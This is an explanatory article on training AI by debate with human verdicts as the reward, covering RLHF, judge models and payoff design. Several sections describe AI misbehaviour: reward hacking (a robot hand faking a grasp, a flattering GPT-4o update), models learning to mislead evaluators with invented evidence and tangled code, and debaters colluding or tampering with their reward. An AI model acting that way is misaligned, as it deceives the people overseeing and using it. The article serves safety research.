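# Training AI by debate with human verdicts as the reward

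## Why human judgement is used to train AI, and where it falls short

Debate training is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge decides which one won, and the verdict is the reward they learn from. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed the method in May 2018. It extends the practice of having people steer an AI system's training by choosing between its outputs. That practice was fairly new at the time and is now routine.

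### How people's choices become a reward

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it observes. A reward is a number that scores how things turned out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat that aims for 70°F. Its policy maps the room's temperature to "heater on" or "heater off", and the thermostat gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the thermostat starts by switching the heater more or less at random, without being told when to switch. Over many trials, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that choices that led to more reward become more likely.

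A chatbot fits the same description, with the user's message as the observation, the reply as the action, and the language model as the policy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's training has the model write replies to a prompt, rates them with a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

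The hard part is finding the score. A video game supplies one. Cleaning a table does not, and a formula that an engineer writes for the robot's sensors may well reward something that only resembles a clean table. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took the score from people instead. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gave each clip a total reward R and turned the totals into a probability that the person would prefer clip A to clip B:

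P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the reward model gives two options equal totals, it predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance. Training adjusted the reward model until its probabilities fitted the choices people had made, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to maximise predicted reward. The reward model makes this practical because people need to give feedback on less than 1% of what the system does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour.

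OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for training chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2022. Engineers first trained the model to imitate good answers, then trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and then used the reward model's scores to train the language model. Developers now combine RLHF with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. According to Lambert, most of the recent innovation has been in verifiable rewards. But many tasks have no such program, so the reward must still come from a person's judgement or from a model that imitates it.

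### Tasks that people can demonstrate, judge, or neither

How useful human judgement is for training AI depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a person can demonstrate the task, such as labelling an image or picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and the system can imitate them. At the next level, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance. For example, people can see whether an unfamiliar robot did a backflip, even though they couldn't control its joints well enough to make it do one. RLHF suits tasks at this level because it assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) says is true of many tasks. The same paper notes that a bare "yes" or "no"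 is as hard to evaluate as it is to produce, but that asking for an explanation usually makes evaluation the easier task again.

At the hardest level, a person cannot judge the result either, even with an explanation. The behaviour may be too complicated to follow, or the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, running a large corporate network, and releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. The consequences of releasing the gene appear long after the AI has received its reward.

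One could train a system to criticise answers as well as give them. That helps only if the person can judge the criticism, which may have a flaw of its own that needs pointing out. Irving and colleagues extend this process into a debate, in which two systems keep attacking each other's arguments until what remains is simple enough for a person to decide. They link the levels of criticism to classes of problems in complexity theory, and by this analogy a judge of limited ability could in principle supervise far stronger debaters.

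### Reward hacking

A judge who cannot tell good work from bad does more harm than noise in the scores would, because training reinforces whatever scores well. This can lead to reward hacking, which Leike and colleagues define as a system getting more reward than its designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward.

The loophole can be in the reward model. In an experiment with Atari games, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy against it. The policy's score from the reward model kept rising while its true game score collapsed. A person watching the game would have seen that something was wrong, and new comparisons could have corrected the reward model.

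Collecting new human comparisons does not help when a model exploits a weakness in human judgement itself. During the 2017 work at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth, which they could do because they knew what had gone wrong. A larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and concluded that this had probably contributed. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a trial with a small number of users looked good. The trial was supposed to reveal problems,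 but it relied on the approval of the same sort of people whose ratings had helped train the model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Reward hacking persists in better models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, with R1-Zero, a related model that had further reinforcement learning, on the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero at 13.9%, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The tasks involve software tools, so these rates reflect the general tendency to hack rewards, not the deception of people.

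### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches language models to fool the people who assess them. They used two small models that are now well out of date, Llama-2-7B for questions about long passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. For the questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team tried two reward models for this task, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's judgements of the task itself. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. These tests stood in for human checking because people in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests of their own.

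The team then hired 35 evaluators for the questions and 10 students for the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task had 250 items, and the researchers knew the right answers.

| Setting | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as right, before and after |
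|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models became more convincing, but their correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. When answering questions, they invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When programming, they wrote tangled code that was hard to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. When the team used true correctness as the reward, the models improved, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

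Researchers dispute how much this shows about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the training runs had cut the passages so short that some 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passages. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then repeated the general reward model setting with the full passages, a newer model that could fit them in its context, and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they used the new model with the old cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the gain. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators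 or rerun the other two settings.

In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the re-examination, the original team said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the passage imitates a person with no time to read it. The second point has some force, since a judge who lacks the relevant information is the difficulty at the hardest of the three levels. The cuts to the model's own input are harder to defend. A model that cannot find the right answer can learn little except persuasion, whereas the worry about advanced systems is that they know more than the judge. The human results are therefore evidence that people fall for arguments trained against a reward model that cannot see the passage, but only weak evidence of how often a well-built RLHF run has that effect. Chandna and colleagues do accept that optimising for human approval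 creates an incentive to mislead.

### From Go to debate

Board games offer a way to judge play that is better than one's own. The program AlphaZero learned Go by self-play, which means training against copies of itself. Go is zero-sum, meaning whatever one side gains, the other loses. This makes self-play a convenient way to train, because a beginner only needs to beat another beginner, and each time one side improves, the other faces a stronger opponent.

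Suppose AlphaZero proposes a move in Go that a novice can't evaluate. A second copy of AlphaZero can play the strongest reply it finds, the first copy can answer, and so on until the game ends and the novice counts the score. Irving and colleagues treat this as a debate about the proposed move. One game covers only a small fraction of the possible continuations, but it is evidence about the move because an equally strong opponent was trying to exploit any mistake. The quality of that evidence depends on how well the opponent plays, since a bad move can win if the second copy overlooks the refutation.

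The analogy with Go is looser for debate training because a person, rather than the rules, decides who wins. That person can be wrong, and training will reward arguments that exploit the judge's errors as readily as it rewarded the robot hand's trick. The proposal rests on the hope that the opponent will expose such arguments, because each debater is rewarded for beating the other. Whether opponents will do this reliably was left to experiment.

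The idea came out of Christiano's work on breaking hard questions into easier ones that a language model could answer honestly. Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, told Quanta Magazine, for *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that debate began as a variant of that scheme in which successive arguments break the question down. The language models of 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so the paper is mostly conceptual argument, with one small experiment on images of handwritten digits. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (3 May 2018), compared the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. It also warned that people might be too biased or not clever enough to judge well even once the dispute had narrowed, and that debaters might need so much more computation than systems that answer directly that nobody would use them.

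"Debate" has since acquired another meaning. In work from 2023 that Quanta Magazine describes, several copies of a language model discussed a question until they agreed on an answer, and the answers were more often correct. The copies have no judge to convince, and the discussion uses extra computation on one question without changing the model. In debate training, the argument happens before the system is used, and the verdicts change the model. Irving and colleagues point out that the finished system can then answer without debating, although it could still rehearse a debate to strengthen its answer. A better answer after a group discussion is therefore no evidence that rewarding debaters for winning makes them more truthful.

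## How a debate round becomes a reward

A debate round starts with a question and ends with a number for each debater. In the simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript of the question, answers and statements, and decides who won.

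### A round about a holiday

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who decided now would pick Bob. But Alice argues that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

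The debate ends when a debater resigns, expecting no further statement to change the judge's mind, or when the debaters have used all their statements. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure at every stage, first of Bali, then of Alaska, and then of Bali again.

Alice also loses if she abandons Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii, even though this would be a helpful suggestion between friends. By switching, she concedes that Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska, and the verdict is supposed to measure how good the opening answers were. If Hawaii beats both, Alice should have opened with it, and losing makes her more likely to do so in later rounds.

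The verdict can be a plain win or loss, or a number r between 0 and 1 for how far the judge sided with Alice. Alice then receives r and Bob receives 1 − r. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gets this number from a language model that judges each transcript eight times. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives V to one debater and −V to the other, with V between −1 and 1. Setting V = 2r − 1 converts one scheme into the other. Only the second is strictly zero-sum, because r and 1 − r add up to 1. The difference doesn't affect how the debaters should play, since adding a fixed amount to every reward does not change which strategy is best.

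### One line of argument out of many

The full case for Bali would cover its beaches, its weather in February, the flights, and every reply to each point. If each statement could take ten sensible forms, a round of four statements could go 10,000 different ways, and the judge sees only one of them.

A single line of argument can be enough because the debaters choose it while trying to beat each other. Alice should raise the strongest objection to Bali she can find. If the passport was the best objection available and Bob answered it, he could have answered the weaker ones too. Under optimal play, meaning that neither debater could do better by changing strategy, the single line therefore gives the same result as the whole tree of possible arguments. If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, the two opening answers are enough, since a debater who names anything short of the best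 destination loses to an opponent who names the best. As in Go, this depends on strong play. If Alice overlooks that every hotel in Bali is full, Bob's win is little evidence that Bali is the better choice.

Following one line of argument also reduces what the judge has to know. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater writes a large software change and its opponent reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which version the company runs.

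Debaters can shorten a long chain of reasoning in a similar way. Alice states what her argument has established by the halfway point, Bob chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this with the chosen half. Ten such choices reduce an argument of about 1,000 steps to a single step. If the question or answer is too large for a person to read, such as a 100-page report, the debaters can show the judge short extracts, provided they cannot fake them. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

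After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, because the later statements in training debates already determined how much reward each opening answer earned. Irving and colleagues compare this with other reinforcement learning methods that train a second network to assist the first and then use only the first. A robot or software agent would need a debate about every action during training, but could then act without one.

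### The debaters' objective

Let J(q, a, s) be the verdict for Alice on question q, with answers a and statements s. Her aim is to choose a strategy A that gets the highest expected verdict against the most damaging strategy B that Bob could adopt:

max over A, min over B, of E[ J(q, a, s) ]

E is the average over questions and any randomness in the debaters and the judge. When each verdict is a win or a loss, this average is Alice's probability of winning. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) writes the payoffs in this form, with the first debater's payoff equal to the probability that the judge accepts that debater's claim and the second debater's equal to 1 minus that probability.

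Once the question and both answers are fixed, the same idea applies statement by statement. For four statements, with Alice speaking first, the result of optimal play is

max over s₁, min over s₂, max over s₃, min over s₄, of J(q, a, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use a standard result about zero-sum games to simplify the choice of an opening answer. All optimal strategies in such a game lead to the same expected payoff, called the value of the game, so each pair of answers has a single value. If the value is 0.8 for defending Bali against Alaska, a debater that predicts its opponent will say Bali can expect a payoff of 0.2 from answering Alaska.

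The formulas include the judge's verdict but not whether the answer is true. At optimal play, the verdict matches the truth only if honest answers are easier to defend before this judge, which Irving and colleagues treat as an assumption to test. Training improves both debaters in small steps instead of solving the max-min problem directly, and it relies on them ending up near optimal play.

### Stretching a few human verdicts

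People cannot judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues propose training a judge model on a sample of human verdicts, much like a reward model, and letting it decide most of the debates. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model with the cross-entropy loss, which for debates takes the form

loss = − Σ [ h log J + (1 − h) log(1 − J) ]

The sum runs over the debates that people have judged. J is the judge model's probability that Alice won, and h is 1 if the person chose Alice, 0 if the person chose Bob, and ½ for a tie. Suppose the model gives Alice a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss for that debate is 0.22 if the person chose Alice and 1.61 if the person chose Bob, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since human raters make some errors even when the choice is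 easy. Under that assumption, the predicted probability never rises above 95%.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, built a judge model this way by fine-tuning GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from two earlier experiments. The model was overconfident when asked to state its confidence as a number, so they instead used the probability it assigned to each debater's name. Fine-tuning also addressed the model's tendency to agree. Before fine-tuning, it sided with a lone AI adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time.

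Each of the two training iterations used 1,252 questions, with two rounds per question and four possible endings per round, or 10,016 verdicts per iteration. If a person had spent ten minutes on each verdict, one iteration would have taken about 1,670 hours of reading.

Irving and colleagues argue that a judge model may be weaker than the debaters because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The judge of the software debate, for instance, needs only a version number. Researchers can check how well the model substitutes for a human judge by showing both the same debates. Kenton and colleagues deliberately paired a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class debater with a weaker judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to imitate a future in which the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees.

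*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests the hypothesis that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and reports data consistent with it. The judge model must also evaluate arguments unlike those it was trained on. Arnesen and colleagues found that their judge model sided with their own adviser only 36% of the time before that adviser was trained to persuade it. They suspected that the adviser's unfamiliar style was the cause, since the judge model had been trained on arguments from people and GPT-4-Turbo. Each training update changes the debaters' style further, so a judge model that initially agrees closely with human judges may come to agree with them less unless people keep judging new debates.

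Kenton and colleagues used a judge model that works from written instructions and stays frozen throughout training, with no new human verdicts. Anything the judge learned about human judgement came from its earlier training, so the result tests debate as a training method more than it tests debate with human judges.

### From verdict to weight update

The weights of a language model are the numbers that determine how likely it is to write any given statement. The classic way to adjust them is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) writes out in full. In a debate, all the reward arrives at the end, which simplifies the rule. With a baseline b subtracted from the reward, as is usual, it becomes

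θ ← θ + α Σ (r − b) ∇ log π(sₜ | transcript so far)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, and π for the probability the model gives to statement sₜ. The sum runs over the opening answer and all the debater's statements. Lambert explains such a rule as the product of two parts. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the direction in which the weights must move to make the statement more likely. The number in front of it measures how good the outcome was. The update makes the statement more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

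The baseline is typically the average reward over comparable rounds. In an invented example, Alice and Bob debate the holiday question four times, and the judge gives Alice 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Her mean is 0.5, and so is Bob's.

| Round | Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Alice's reward | Push on Alice | Bob's reward | Push on Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bali | Alaska | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
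| 2 | Bali | Alaska | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 3 | Alaska | Bali | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 4 | Alaska | Bali | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | +0.4 |

Everything Alice said in round 1 becomes more likely, and everything she said in round 4 becomes less likely. Without the subtraction, all four rounds would make her statements more likely, by different amounts, and the learning would be noisier. The subtraction also shows that the payoffs r and 1 − r work like zero-sum ones. If Bob received −r instead of 1 − r, his mean would be −0.5 and his four pushes would be the same.

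Suppose that Alice can only open with Bali or Alaska, keeps one score for each, and starts with even odds. Her probability of choosing Bali depends on the gap between the scores, as in the reward model's formula for comparing two clips. At even odds, the gradient for a chosen destination is +½ on its own score and −½ on the other. Over the four rounds, the pushes add up to +0.6 for Bali and −0.6 for Alaska. With a step size of 0.1, this opens a gap of 0.12 between the scores, so Alice now chooses Bali 53% of the time. Bob's results also favor Bali, since he lost with Alaska and won with Bali. The pushes on the two debaters add up to zero in every round, but they don't cancel because they apply to different statements.

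The rule assigns credit crudely. Even if Alice's passport objection in round 4 was the best statement of the debate, and she lost only because Alaska was a poor answer, the update makes the objection less likely. Leike and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, and they count it as an advantage of learned rewards that the algorithm has to solve it instead of the person. The judge only has to say who won, not which statement decided the debate. Over many debates, a good objection should appear in more wins than losses, and the errors average out.

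### How little a verdict tells the debaters

Averaging takes many rounds because a verdict carries little information. If Alice wins with probability p, a win-or-loss verdict carries

H(p) = − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, when the debaters are evenly matched. If Alice wins 90% of the time, it falls to 0.47 bits, since her victories are hardly news. That single bit has to serve for every statement in the round. In a debate of 400 words, it comes to at most 1/400 of a bit per word. Averaging eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues do, allows nine possible scores, which could carry at most 3.2 bits.

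This problem affects reinforcement learning for language models in general. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* observes that each episode teaches a fixed number of bits, no matter how many tokens (words or parts of words) it uses. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts this with a model's initial training on text, where every token provides a signal. A reinforcement learning episode may use hundreds of thousands of tokens before the model receives a single reward.

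Researchers can learn more about each speech by replaying part of a debate. Arnesen and colleagues had the model write two alternative speeches at each of the trained debater's turns, and continued the debate separately from each. With two turns, this produces four endings. Suppose their verdicts are again 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, where the first two follow one opening speech and the last two follow the other. Averaging each pair gives the opening speeches estimated rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. Comparing 0.9 with 0.7 evaluates only the second speech, because everything before it was the same.

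The team used these numbers in a variant of direct preference optimisation rather than in REINFORCE. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs and a preference between them. Their variant converts the gap in estimated reward between two speeches into a target probability of preferring the better one. With the setting they used for debate, a gap of 0.6 gives a target of 98.5% and a gap of 0.2 gives 80%.

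Kenton and colleagues pick one turn at random, play the debate once up to that point, and then sample several alternatives for that turn. They continue the debate from each alternative to its own verdict, and only the statements at the chosen turn contribute to the update. Each verdict still depends partly on chance in the later turns, but the algorithm no longer penalizes earlier statements for a later mistake. Both methods require more debating for each question.

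### What the judge rewards

The reward depends on what the judge thinks winning means. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." They would also have the judge punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the original question stays open. Refuting one of the opponent's points should be enough to win, whereas in competitive debating between people, a team loses marks for every point it leaves unanswered. The rules differ because the AI debate follows a single line of argument. If one refutation were not enough, a debater could hide a false claim among many true ones. Some good arguments, though, combine many pieces of weak evidence and don't depend on any single piece. For these, the debaters could state their confidence in each piece, so that the opponent can attack a weak one only if the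 stated confidence is too high.

The judge should also accept "I don't know" from a debater that can justify it. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. In a board game, Alice could claim that nobody can settle the result within 100 moves. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay, and Alice has justified her claim if the game is still going after 100 moves. If debaters didn't have to justify it, "I don't know" would be a safe answer to every question. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might miss a debater that wins with a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance.

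Instructions that sound simpler can make the judge's job harder. Kenton and colleagues tell their judge to decide based on whether Alice's final answer is correct, regardless of how good her reasoning is. If Bob finds a faulty step, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is right, which can require solving the problem.

Rewards affect the debaters' behavior more than instructions do. In the same experiments, one of Bob's prompts was to confirm Alice's solution if it was correct, although his reward was still 1 − r. Late in training he rarely confirmed it, and he behaved just as he did when prompted for the strongest evidence against her.

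### Who answers, and in what order

In the holiday example, each debater defends an answer and the judge picks one. In this two-answer debate, the judge only has to compare the answers, which is often easier than giving an absolute score. Each debater chooses its own answer, so neither has to argue for a falsehood. But two copies of a good model will often choose the same answer and have little to disagree about.

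In a proposer-critic debate, one debater gives an answer and the other criticises it, which guarantees a disagreement. Kenton and colleagues used this format in their experiments. But the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the answer, even when the answer is right, so it has a reason to fool the judge. Irving and colleagues saw the lack of such a debater as one advantage of their original design.

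In a third arrangement, researchers assign the answers. Arnesen and colleagues gave one debater the correct answer to a reading comprehension question and the other a tempting wrong one. Researchers can then easily check whether the judge identifies the correct answer, but not whether debate training improves a model's own answers, because the debaters are rewarded only for their arguments.

Turn order matters because whoever speaks last can respond to everything. Kovařík and Carey show this in a simple model where the debaters reveal facts one at a time, one trying to raise the judge's final estimate and the other trying to lower it. The debater trying to raise the estimate never does better by speaking first than by speaking second. They remove the advantage on average by choosing the first speaker at random. One could also hold two debates with the roles swapped and have the judge decide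 who did better overall, but the judge would have to read twice as much. If the judge gives scores, the disadvantaged side could get a fixed bonus, like the 6.5 points the second player gets in Go.

Having debaters make their statements simultaneously treats them alike. In the setup used by Arnesen and colleagues, each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then responds. When statements are simultaneous, the best strategy may be to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Irving and colleagues warn that such a game may be harder to learn.

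Making the debaters commit to a claim in advance also prevents a liar from changing the story to suit the evidence already revealed. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing six pixels of an image to a judge model that could not see the rest. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time when the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it.

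### Graded scores and shared weights

A win-or-loss verdict encourages a losing debater to gamble, just as a Go player who is behind starts a risky fight because losing by 30 points is no worse than losing by one. Suppose Alice's careful argument would certainly score 0.4, while a misleading one would have a 30% chance of scoring 0.8 and would otherwise score 0.1. If any score above 0.5 counts as a win, the misleading argument wins 30% of the time and the careful one never does. If the score itself is the reward, the careful argument is better, because the misleading one averages only 0.31. Graded scores remove the incentive to gamble in this case, but they require more of the judge, and Irving and colleagues were unsure how to obtain them from people. A judge model can supply them by voting repeatedly or by reporting a probability. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues rewards the debaters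 in every round of the argument. One debater estimates how likely various claims are to be true, and the other earns reward by correctly saying which estimates are too high or too low.

Debate also needs opponents of similar strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. The usual solution is self-play, where the same model plays both parts under different prompts. In the proposer-critic experiments of Kenton and colleagues, roughly half of each batch trains the model as Alice and half as Bob. They note that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, and that giving each role its own weights would double the memory required.

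Equally strong debaters may still differ in how much they know about what the other is doing. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make an intentional lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Kenton and colleagues instead have each debater reason before it speaks, and hide that reasoning from both the opponent and the judge.

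### Why the payoffs stay zero-sum

Debate relies on each debater to expose the other's errors, so each must gain when the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, which might seem safer and less likely to teach deception than rewarding them for being convincing. They rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that could serve as the reward. The judge would have to decide whether both debaters seemed honest, and they could earn the reward by telling lies that agreed with each other.

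Vojtěch Kovařík, in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, shows that much milder changes can have the same effect. A debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carries a 10% risk of confusing the judge. Suppose that its chance was 50% to begin with, and that the 5-point gain applies if the judge follows the explanation. If a confused judge declares a draw worth half a win, speaking up is worth

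0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545

which is better than 0.5, so the debater points out the flaw. Now suppose that the designers penalise both debaters for an inconclusive debate, hoping for clearer arguments. The second term disappears, speaking up is worth 0.495, and the debater does better by keeping quiet about a fatal flaw. Any rule that lets the debaters' combined reward rise or fall gives them a shared interest, and sometimes protecting it will mean sparing the opponent. With zero-sum payoffs there is nothing to share. Irving and colleagues add that optimal play stays the same even if debaters remember earlier rounds, so they gain nothing by taking turns to lose.

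Working systems depart slightly from the zero-sum rule. Kenton and colleagues penalize a debater whose criticism or rebuttal exceeds a limit of 50 to 150 words, but they don't add the penalty to the opponent's reward. Each penalty depends only on the debater's own text, so it leaves the debaters little to collude over. However, it can discourage them from speaking up, as in Kovařík's example. A critic that needs 200 words to explain a subtle error may score higher by raising a simpler complaint, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can keep useful explanations from the judge.

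Opposed payoffs also do not guarantee opposed goals. In the discussion below Kovařík's post, one commenter imagines a reward that comes from a person pressing a button. One system might learn the goal of getting the button pressed, while the other learns the goal of keeping current out of the wire behind it. These goals conflict perfectly during training, but both systems could achieve them by persuading the person to disconnect the button and then press it. Kovařík replies that copies of the same model would rarely differ in this way, and that preventing an AI system from tampering with its own reward is a problem for any training method. The first point is another reason to use shared weights. The second means that developers cannot count on the opposing debater to report tampering and need other safeguards against it.

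## What the debater is expected to learn about human values

Before its first debate, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about morals, tastes and customs. That text includes cruel views as well as kind ones, and nothing in it marks which ones the model should act on. The only signal that debate training adds is which side the judges prefer, so the debaters never receive an explicit list of human values.

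*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines human values as people's full set of detailed preferences, rather than general goals such as happiness or loyalty. The paper gives two reasons for learning these values indirectly. People often have sound intuitions about a case without being able to state the rule behind them, and the rules they can state depend on facts. For example, a rule that mentions gender only works if the system can recognise gender, and Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial classifiers with a 1% error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time.

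Irving and Askell therefore favour learning values from people's judgements of particular cases, as a reward model does. Such a model might learn that "rain falls from clouds", "rain is good for plants" and "many people dislike rain" are all good things to say, without labels showing which concern facts and which concern preferences.

Debate mixes facts and values because the judge's suggested instruction is to reward the most useful true statement, and what counts as useful depends on the judge's values. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), the host objected that much of ethics is hidden in the word "useful". Irving agreed that the word involves ethics, but expected the debaters to argue about the ethics openly. If the question is what someone should do, a good debate has to cover why one action is better than another.

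### Should we interview Eve?

Irving and colleagues give "Should we interview Eve?" as a sample question, with Eve's résumé and links to her past work as background. They don't write out a debate, so the one here is invented. Eve has applied for a programming job. Alice answers yes and Bob answers no.

| Statement | Facts the judge can check | What depends on the judge's values |
|---|---|---|
| Bob: Eve hasn't had a job for two years. | The dates on the résumé | Whether a gap should count against her |
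| Alice: She was caring for her father, and she published working software in that time. | Her letter and the linked code | How much allowance to make for family duties |
| Bob: Another applicant has three more years of experience. | The other résumé | Whether to prefer experience or promise |
| Alice: An interview costs an hour, and rejecting her could cost you a good colleague. | How long interviews take and how similar applicants turned out | How to weigh a wasted hour against a missed chance |

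If Eve's code doesn't run, Bob can show this and Alice will probably lose. No document can settle the entries in the right-hand column. Two judges could accept every fact in the debate and still disagree, because one thinks employers owe carers a second chance and the other thinks the team's deadline comes first. Alice would get a reward of 1 from the first judge and 0 from the second for the same statements.

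The debater also can't tell from a single verdict which consideration decided it. A judge who sides with Bob may disapprove of career gaps or may doubt that the code works. Only a pattern over many debates can separate the two. If applicants with gaps tend to win when they were caring for someone and lose when they offer no explanation, training will favour answers that draw this distinction, even though nobody has stated it as a rule. The finished system can then apply the distinction to new applicants.

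The judges themselves might reject the pattern. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real employers and varied whether the name at the top sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply, even when the résumés were otherwise identical. A system trained directly on such choices would also learn the discrimination. In a debate, the opponent can point out that an objection to Eve rests on her name. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that this is an advantage over amplification, a related scheme in which people break a question into parts themselves. A well-meaning group may never think to ask whether the name influenced them, but a debater has a reason to ask because it can help them win.

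Researchers can use the same case to test debate on a question of value without knowing the right answer. Even if they don't know whether Eve deserves an interview, they can be confident that her name shouldn't change the answer. If a debater could win more often by subtly using the name to make the judge uneasy, debate would fail the test.

### The judgement a person would reach after hearing both sides

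Debate training aims at the judgement a person would reach after hearing the best arguments on each side, because first reactions are unreliable. Irving and Askell attribute this to bias, missing knowledge and limited time. Deciding whether an injury was malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law, and designing the best transit system for a city takes more calculation than anyone can do in their head. Irving and Askell still think such questions have right answers. The right answer is what the person would say if they had been shown their biases, had all the world's knowledge, and could think for as long as they liked.

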